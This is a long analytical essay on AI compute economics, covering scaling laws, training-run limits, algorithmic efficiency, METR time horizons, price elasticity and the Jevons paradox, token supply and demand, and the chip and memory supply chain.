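L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term, with A at about 406, is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third, with B at about 411, is the penalty for too little data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less data.

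For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. Making both numbers ten times as large takes 100 times the compute and lowers the excess to 0.12. Each further halving takes about another hundredfold increase in compute, so progress by scale alone needs a lot of chips. But better data or a better design can lower the constants A and B, and then the same chips produce a better model.

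### How large a training run could get

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, estimated how far scaling could go. It considered four limits on a single training run: power, chips, data and latency, which is the time signals need to pass through the network. Each update to a model has to finish before the next one starts, so beyond some point extra chips no longer make training faster.

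| Limit | What they expected by 2030 | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030 if someone was willing to pay for it. Power and chips looked like the tightest limits.

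Power has kept up so far. Amazon's New Carlisle site already has about a gigawatt, the bottom of the range for 2030. Chip supply is also growing quickly. Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nobody has tested the latency limit, because no known training run comes within a factor of 1,000 of it.

Whether data will limit progress is harder to judge. Under the scaling law, larger models need more text, and the internet isn't growing fast enough to supply it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, point out that labs also train models on up to 100 times as much data as the scaling law gives, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Labs now use a lot of synthetic data, which is generated by other models. Patel and Han have no particular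 reason to think synthetic data will fail, but they did not test it, and they expect pretraining to stall if it adds little.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining has not stalled yet. Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a private sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, according to Cotra and Denain (2026) in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as the first confirmation from inside a closed lab that pretraining is still not plateauing. However, the sample is small, and the results don't separate the effects of more compute and better methods.

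The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, runs would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from there, slightly below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds since 2020. So the 2024 forecast still looks feasible, though it is less clear that labs want runs that large.

### Better models from modest runs

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, at most a fifth of Grok 4's total, and some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in capabilities in recent years and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute the company's models took.

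The figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). It covers only most of Anthropic's models, and in a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov argues that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. The company's motives give little reason to doubt the figure. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wants regulators to lower their compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which he thinks would affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

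Older models show how much capability can change after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer.

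*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year. Because old and new models rarely take the same tests, the paper places them on a common scale. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and uses the gap between the two to predict the model's score. Benchmarks that some models share make it possible to compare models that have none in common.

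The estimate depends on knowing how much compute each model took, which labs usually keep secret. If public guesses for recent models are too high, as Kaplan says they are for Anthropic's, efficiency may have improved even faster than estimated.

Patel and Han found much slower progress in small experiments. They combined the best public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

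The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and the labs' private methods. They also think small tests miss the main benefit of better model designs, which is to make very large training runs possible. Older designs tend to break down as models grow. Some algorithmic progress is therefore of little use without more chips and can't substitute for them.

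### Time horizons and compute

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks AI can do. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the time the professionals took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

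The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about 196 days, or 6.4 months.

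Horizons have not followed the supply of chips very closely. The computing power that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet horizons began to grow faster over the same period. Reinforcement learning is a likely reason. It used little compute at first, so labs could expand it many times over without many more chips. Once it takes a large share of their compute, labs can't keep expanding it that way, and horizons may then depend more on new data centers than they do now.

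The trend in METR's time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The lengths of the time horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human task times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

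AI's performance on real work lags well behind its performance on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. A steep METR curve is therefore better evidence of technical progress than of what customers will pay for.

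### Where the compute goes

If training a frontier model takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a single training run explains little of why Anthropic needs so many computers. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 and that its annual spending is growing fourfold a year. The run would therefore account for between 1% and 2% of that quarter's computing costs.

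Serving customers takes up part of the rest. Research takes a good deal too, in ways that the size of the final run doesn't reveal:

- Researchers try out many ideas that never reach a finished model. Small tests are cheap, since ten million runs of the size Patel and Han used would add up to one run of 10²⁶ operations. But a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so labs have to repeat the promising tests at greater scale.
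- In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory while a model writes, so they perform fewer operations per hour than in pretraining. Counting operations understates how many chips the work occupies.
- Researchers hand more of their work to AI agents, which can run for hours and in large numbers. The value of the coding-agent use of OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI.

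Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His two statements are compatible if labs use most of their compute to discover better algorithms and only a little to train each model that uses them.

Computing power could become a tighter limit as AI takes over research, because an AI researcher needs chips to run on as well as chips for its experiments. METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Outsiders can't check these findings properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the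 evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Skipping a final training run of this size would free very little capacity, which complicates MacCarthy and Klaus's suggestion that labs train less. To free a lot, a lab would have to cut its research and risk falling behind its rivals for good.

### What a slower buildout would do to AI

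Suppose capability rises by equal steps each time effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a given factor. The world's AI compute grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At those rates, effective compute grows nearly 16-fold a year. The table compares how fast capability would advance over the next year in other cases with how fast it would advance at that growth rate. It assumes that no chips go out of use and that research keeps its share of them.

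| New chips | Efficiency gain | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries keep growing | sixfold | 100% |
| Deliveries stay at this year's level | sixfold | 83% |
| Deliveries stay at this year's level | threefold | 57% |
| No deliveries at all | sixfold | 65% |
| No deliveries at all | threefold | 40% |

A company that stops expanding keeps the chips it has, so even a complete halt to deliveries would slow AI progress but not stop it. How much it slows depends heavily on whether algorithms keep improving when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. Nobody has measured this effect well, so the threefold rows are guesses. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, though, because research uses so much compute.

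Labs could also protect research by serving fewer customers, though a lab that needs revenue to pay its leases might cut research to keep serving customers. Building less infrastructure would therefore probably slow AI progress, but by less than the most enthusiastic builders imply, at least for the first year or two.

### Progress without new data centers

The reverse claim, that continued AI progress guarantees more infrastructure building, is weaker. The three Claude Sonnet models show that a lab can improve its product a lot without a better pretrained base model. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up even if training runs hardly grow, as AI does more of the work on algorithms.

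So far, AI progress and spending have risen together. Anthropic's compute bill kept growing fourfold a year while most of its models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is decent evidence that labs find uses for more chips as their methods improve, but it comes from a period when investors were eager to fund them and customers were adopting AI for the first time. The pattern will last only if total use grows enough as AI gets cheaper and the added revenue covers the bill. Better models don't guarantee either. Under the accelerator principle, investment depends on how much demand grows, so builders could have less work than they do now even if compute keeps growing at a healthy rate.

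### What a stall would look like

AI progress could stall if several limits arrived at about the same time. Synthetic data might stop helping pretraining, and reinforcement learning might use so much compute that labs could no longer expand it quickly. Reinforcement learning might also run out of suitable tasks, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI stayed weak at this kind of judgment, it would also do less to speed up research.

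Labs would probably see the first sign that scaling was falling short, when a large training run ended with a higher loss than the scaling law had predicted. Outsiders would rarely hear of it in time. On its own, it would be weak evidence that progress was ending, since OpenAI's models improved for almost three years while their loss hardly changed. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models. If loss stopped falling, progress might therefore continue at about half its current pace.

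Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, is a better public signal, and it currently shows no stall. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and higher than the earlier trend predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. One weak release would mean little. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps. Progress was nonetheless fast over the following year. It would be much more worrying if, for a year, new models from several labs all fell below the trend despite larger clusters, especially if they also stopped improving on open-ended work.

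Data center spending would react late. Labs would first have less reason to compete for research compute, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for the newest model. But companies would still receive the chips they had ordered, and could use them to run existing models for as long as demand for those models kept growing.

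## Whether cheaper AI raises or cuts the demand for computing

Better algorithms reduce the compute each task takes, but they also make tasks cheaper, so people run more of them. MacCarthy and Klaus expect the saving to outweigh the extra use, while Jassy is building on the assumption that the extra use will be larger.

### How efficiency changes the need for compute

Suppose efficiency rises by a factor E in a year, so that a task takes 1/E of the compute it took before. If competition pushes prices down in step, the task also costs 1/E as much. How many more tasks customers then run depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. If the elasticity stays constant as prices fall, they run Eᵉ times as many. The compute they need is the number of tasks times the compute per task, so it changes by a factor of

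Eᵉ × 1/E = Eᵉ⁻¹.

If the price elasticity of demand for AI is one, the extra use that lower prices bring offsets the computing that efficiency saves. Customers need fewer chips if the elasticity is below one and more if it is above one. Ho and colleagues estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold a year, which can serve as an example of such a gain, though the efficiency of running models may improve at a different rate.

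| Price elasticity | Tasks run | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.5 times as many | down 42% |
| 1.0 | 6 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 10.3 times as many | up 71% |

In the first row, use more than triples in a year, but two fifths of the chips still become idle. There can therefore be a glut of chips even when use is growing rapidly.

This arithmetic holds only if sellers pass the whole saving on to customers. If they cut prices to a third while compute per task falls to a sixth, then at an elasticity of 1.3 customers run 4.2 times as many tasks but need 30% less compute. The elasticity would have to be at least 1.63 to keep demand for compute from falling. Labs that have to earn back their investment have a reason to keep part of the saving.

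New capabilities also raise demand, even when prices stay the same. No 2023 model could spend a day fixing software on its own, so nobody would have bought that service at any price. If new capabilities multiply demand by G at unchanged prices, the need for compute changes by a factor of G × Eᵉ⁻¹, where E is the efficiency gain and e is the price elasticity of demand. With a sixfold efficiency gain and an elasticity of 0.7, a G of about 1.7 is enough to keep every chip in use.

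Some new capabilities also take more compute per question. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and they use 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per question, according to an Nvidia chart reproduced by the market research firm TrendForce (2026). Average output per question grew more than fivefold a year between 2023 and 2025, a trend Nvidia profits from. A fivefold rise in tokens per question would cancel most of a sixfold saving on each token.

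### The Jevons paradox

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. The engines made steam power cheap enough for more mines, mills and railways to use. Economists now use the term Jevons paradox for any case where greater efficiency raises the total use of a resource, which in the formula means an elasticity above one. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies the idea to AI and concludes that people spend more on intelligence when it gets cheaper.

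Cheaper AI doesn't by itself raise the demand for computing. A family whose new refrigerator uses a quarter of the electricity doesn't buy three more refrigerators. The Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it, fails when people already have about as much of something as they want, or when the cheaper input is only a small part of the price of what they buy.

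Cheaper AI may reduce the demand for computing at work, because AI is only part of the cost of the finished product. Suppose AI makes up 20% of the cost of a legal review and lawyers' time makes up the rest. If the price of AI falls to a sixth, the review costs only 17% less. Even if demand for reviews is very elastic, at 2, clients order just 44% more of them. Each review uses a sixth as much compute as before, so the total compute needed falls by 76%. The elasticity of demand for reviews with respect to the price of AI is only 0.2.

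This would change if AI took over the lawyers' part too, which would be a new capability and would probably use much more compute. The paradox is most likely to hold where AI does nearly the whole job, or where customers want far more of the output than they could afford to buy from people.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, from 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a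 question.

The price fell more slowly for games, at 7 to 10-fold a year, and faster for math, at 16 to 19-fold. The decline also slows over time. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first seller can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

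Cheaper hardware contributes little to the price decline. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises by about 49% a year, so most of a 13-fold fall must come from other sources, mainly smaller models and better software. Other estimates of the price decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found annual declines of 5 to 10-fold, and an older analysis by Epoch AI found declines of 9 to 900-fold, depending on the task.

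Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at the whole market and found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and used a regression to estimate how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The fall came entirely from better models arriving at similar prices, and the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year.

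Roodman's result applies to customers who would switch to the cheapest adequate model every time one appeared, while Zhu's index covers every model on offer, including expensive ones that cheaper models match. Actual customers are somewhere in between, and their discounts are private.

The scores are also in some doubt. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that the capability scale depends on and found signs in six that newer models had seen the questions in training, which can make a cheap model look like better value than it is. Leaving out those six made the estimated price decline considerably smaller under two of three statistical methods. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but those data cover only 14 of the 87 models on the frontier that Roodman studied, so they don't refute the 13-fold figure.

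Under the slower estimate, efficiency gains would have a smaller effect on data center demand, whether they raised or lowered it. If compute per task fell by only 40% a year for the models people actually buy, the total compute needed would fall by 14% with an elasticity of 0.7 and rise by 17% with an elasticity of 1.3.

### Why nobody knows the elasticity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures showing that Google and the industry as a whole processed about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier. If this growth were purely a response to a 13-fold fall in price, the price elasticity of demand would be about 0.9, just low enough for efficiency gains to free some chips. But if price is measured by Zhu's average list price, which hardly moved, all of the growth would come from better models and new users rather than cheaper tokens.

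Isolating the effect of price on demand requires a price cut on a model that otherwise stays the same. Such cuts are rare because sellers mostly leave the prices of existing models alone and offer better value by releasing new ones. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market, so price and capability changed together.

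In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer and colleagues (2025) made preliminary estimates of short-run elasticities, using data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. The estimates were just above one, and they concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, a sixfold efficiency gain would raise the need for compute by only 20%. The long-run elasticity could well be higher, since firms take time to build products around cheap AI. But some customers who respond to a price cut are only switching from another model, which adds nothing to total demand.

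### Tokens and the chips that produce them

Epoch AI's May 2026 report on a possible compute crunch looks at supply. It estimates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. Those chips made up about 40% of total computing power at the end of 2025.

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory. Operators spread the cost of each fetch by serving many users together. For a group of B users on a rack of 72 chips, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, Epoch AI gives the time in milliseconds as roughly

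the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B.

The first quantity is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. Up to about 870 users, memory speed limits the rack, and adding users raises its output. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit, and extra users only make everyone wait longer. Real chips fall well short of their specifications, so Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 test runs. The adjusted model implies that chips reach about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed.

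| Prompt length, in tokens | Output of all the chips, in tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000, typical of a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Longer prompts take so much computing because the chips must store and reread the conversation so far. An agent that works on one program for hours can therefore use far more computing than a chatbot that writes the same number of words.

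To estimate demand, Epoch AI looked at the heaviest users, software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At rates between these two, the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI every day would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure assumes that engineers spend the full $300, which they may not.

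Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. With supply starting at 6 billion tokens a second, demand would overtake it in about five months if it started at 4 billion, or in a little over three years if it started at 200 million. These figures support the cloud executives' account of scarcity, but the range is too wide to tell when a shortage would begin. Some of the tenfold growth is a response to falling prices, and much of it may come from small models that need far less computing than Kimi.

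The supply of computing for agents has since grown faster than that estimate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found in November that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while raw compute, the usual count of operations per second, had grown 2.6-fold. Li's index also counts memory and the links between chips, where newer chips have improved most. On a test by Artificial Analysis that replays real coding sessions, one Nvidia GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 ran 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*.

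If supply grows 4.6-fold, the shortage in the same example takes longer to arrive, between six months and more than four years. A company that plans data centers by counting chips could easily overestimate how many it needs.

Demand cannot grow tenfold a year indefinitely while supply grows less than fivefold. OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing faster than the world's total grows for a while, because they use only a minority of the world's AI compute and can take over capacity from others. Epoch AI expects them to run out of capacity to take over within a few years. After that, their growth would depend much more directly on how many chips the industry makes.

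### What happened after DeepSeek

In January 2025, investors suddenly feared that more efficient AI would sharply reduce demand for chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by a hedge fund, had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on math and coding tests and cost a small fraction as much to use. Its report on V3, the model R1 was built on, put the cost of training at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. People asked why American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars if a frontier model cost so little.

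Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American history at the time. Nadella responded with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!"

The $5.6 million was the price of one final training run, though many people misread it. DeepSeek said explicitly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also left out the purchase of the chips.

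Spending went up. By early February, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced plans to spend a combined total of about $320 billion that year, and they ended up spending around $410 billion. Epoch AI put the big companies' capital spending at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia recovered within months and in July 2025 became the first company worth $4 trillion.

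Investors who sold that Monday were wrong about the next two years, but the episode is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox than Nadella's post suggests. R1 made AI cheaper, but it also helped spread reasoning models, which write thousands of extra tokens per answer and can do things earlier models couldn't. Spending might have risen just as much from the new capabilities alone. The companies also had plans and contracts that they would not have cancelled because of one model. The episode does show that a large, sudden gain in efficiency isn't enough by itself to stop the building.

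### Customers who choose cheaper models

Most of the evidence that customers are economizing comes from how they divide their work between models. For example, MacCarthy and Klaus describe a leveling off of Fable 5's share.

Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. A company that moves 80% of its work from GPT-5.5 to Kimi reduces its bill by 69%. It saves less compute than money, because part of the price difference is profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI has a gross margin of about 50% and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If that is right, the company's compute falls by about 59%, and it would then have to run 2.4 times as much work to use as many chips as before.

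Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks that open models threaten the frontier labs less than people suppose, because the labs' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good defense of the labs' market share, but it doesn't apply to data center owners, who lose the same amount of work whether a customer switches to a small model from OpenAI or one from China.

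So far, the companies selling cheaper AI have earned little of the revenue. Six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026). But a seller that charges a tenth as much per token and earns a tenth of the revenue handles just as many tokens, so revenue understates how much customers have shifted to cheaper sellers.

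Limits on use are harder to interpret because both buyers and sellers impose them. Goldman Sachs bars most of its staff from advanced tools, a sign that the benefit doesn't cover the cost and risk. Anthropic, by contrast, reduced what subscribers could use at peak hours this spring because it was short of chips. Apple's allowance is also a cap, but it is $300 a day, or about $75,000 over a working year, so it doesn't mean that Apple is losing interest in AI.

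The chip shortage could also explain a shift toward small models. Scarce chips make large models expensive, which gives customers a reason to save them for the hardest work. Epoch AI predicted this in May, along with rising prices for the largest models. Zhu's index stopped falling between January and July 2026, as it would in a shortage, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a further decline. Customers should return to large models as new data centers open if scarcity caused the shift, but not if they are satisfied with the small ones.

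### Whether there is work for the agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the coming chips could run. They assume that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside each AI chip, limits chip production. They use projected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiply that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

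Those chips could run 30 to 170 million agents using today's best models. Because agents work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents. Power and construction delays could postpone the use of some of the chips.

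An hour of an agent's work may produce much more than an hour of a person's, or nothing usable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch staff's own jobs. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Someone has to check such work. If every ten hours of an agent's time required one hour of a person's, 30 million agents would need almost 13 million full-time reviewers, and 170 million would need 71 million. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would need 800 million. At that point, a shortage of reviewers would limit use, and cheaper tokens would do little to increase it.

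Agents can also generate work for one another. A lab can set a thousand agents to try different solutions to one problem and have a computer choose the best, so no person has to read the other 999. This kind of demand for computing has no obvious limit in software, mathematics and AI research, where computers can check many of the answers. Most office work has no such check, and most customers would need a good reason to pay for 999 rejected attempts.

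The revenue figures suggest that supply would far exceed demand at current prices. Li and Bye calculate that companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if they sold only 20% of the compute to paying users at those prices. If the leading labs' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell that 20% for $1 trillion, companies would have to charge 62% to 81% less than they do now for the same use of a chip.

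Some price cuts of this size would be harmless, because better algorithms would let each chip do more tasks. But each chip would earn less per hour, and owners in the earlier example stopped covering their costs when rents fell by 30%. The labs could also keep more of the compute for research, if someone pays for it. So the agent estimate better supports the view that AI will succeed while its builders lose money than the view that nobody will use the machines.

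### When efficiency would stop the building

The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year, and there is little sign that much of it is idle. Given a sixfold gain in efficiency, new capabilities and new users must have multiplied demand by about 4.5 if the elasticity was 0.7, or by 1.5 if it was 1.3. Some of this increase in demand came from labs' research, which investors partly fund.

A slowdown in that growth would affect builders once companies needed to add less compute than they did the year before. Suppose companies had 100 units of compute a year ago and have 260 now, so they added 160. They will need another 160 next year only if demand for compute grows by 62%. The table shows the growth that must come from new capabilities and users at unchanged prices, if efficiency again improves sixfold and no chips retire.

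| Price elasticity | To keep existing chips busy | To keep deliveries at this year's level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1.0 | none | 1.6-fold |
| 1.3 | none | none |

Cheaper chips would lower the price of AI further and make these targets somewhat easier to reach. Even so, efficiency can stop the building only if elasticity is below one and demand from new capabilities grows much more slowly. At an elasticity of 0.7, growth in that demand could slow from last year's 4.5-fold to 2.8-fold before chip deliveries fell, and to 1.7-fold before existing chips went idle. A complete halt in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, but a fall in orders is much easier to imagine because it takes only a slowdown in demand growth.

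Demand for computing could fall. In one scenario, small models become good enough for most office work, and companies move to them within a year or two. The number of tasks triples, but each one uses a sixth of the compute, halving the compute used for this work. Frontier models keep improving at mathematics and software, where demand is already large, but improve less at the open-ended work that would bring in new customers. Cloud companies' tenants then want fewer chips when they renew their contracts, so the cloud companies cancel orders.

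Chip-hours would reveal the problem better than token counts, which would keep rising throughout, and they would be especially useful if labs published them by model size. If the number of tasks kept increasing while chip-hours fell, efficiency would be the cause, whereas a loss of interest in AI would reduce both. The most useful evidence on elasticity would come from large customers' total bills in the months after a lab cuts the price of an existing model. If those customers spend more than before the cut, the elasticity is above one, at least for them. Labs and cloud companies have these records but publish almost none of them. Rents for a given type of chip, however, are partly public. If rents fell while token use was still rising fast, it would mean that supply and efficiency together had outgrown demand.

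## How fast the supply of chips and memory can grow

Rents for computing also depend on how quickly new chips arrive, and most of the world's AI chips pass through a few factories in Taiwan and South Korea. In June, C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Customers already wanted more chips than TSMC could make.

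### From silicon wafer to server rack

Chip production starts with a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines print circuits on it with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. TSMC runs them in factories called fabs and cuts the finished wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. The industry labels each generation of production in nanometers (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers.

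Memory makers stack thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies and the HBM into one unit, usually with a TSMC process called CoWoS. Foxconn and other assemblers build the finished chips into servers and racks.

| Step | Main suppliers | Rough time to add capacity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other tools | ASML for EUV | A year or more from order to delivery | Tight |
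| Logic dies | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | One and a half to three years for a new fab | Short at 3nm and 2nm |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to three years for a new fab | Short, with SK Hynix nearly sold out through 2029 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor | About a year | Short, despite rapid expansion |
| Servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Months | Increasing output of Nvidia's new Rubin racks |

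Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic die for a chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before it ships. A new fab therefore adds no AI chips to the supply for roughly its first four months.

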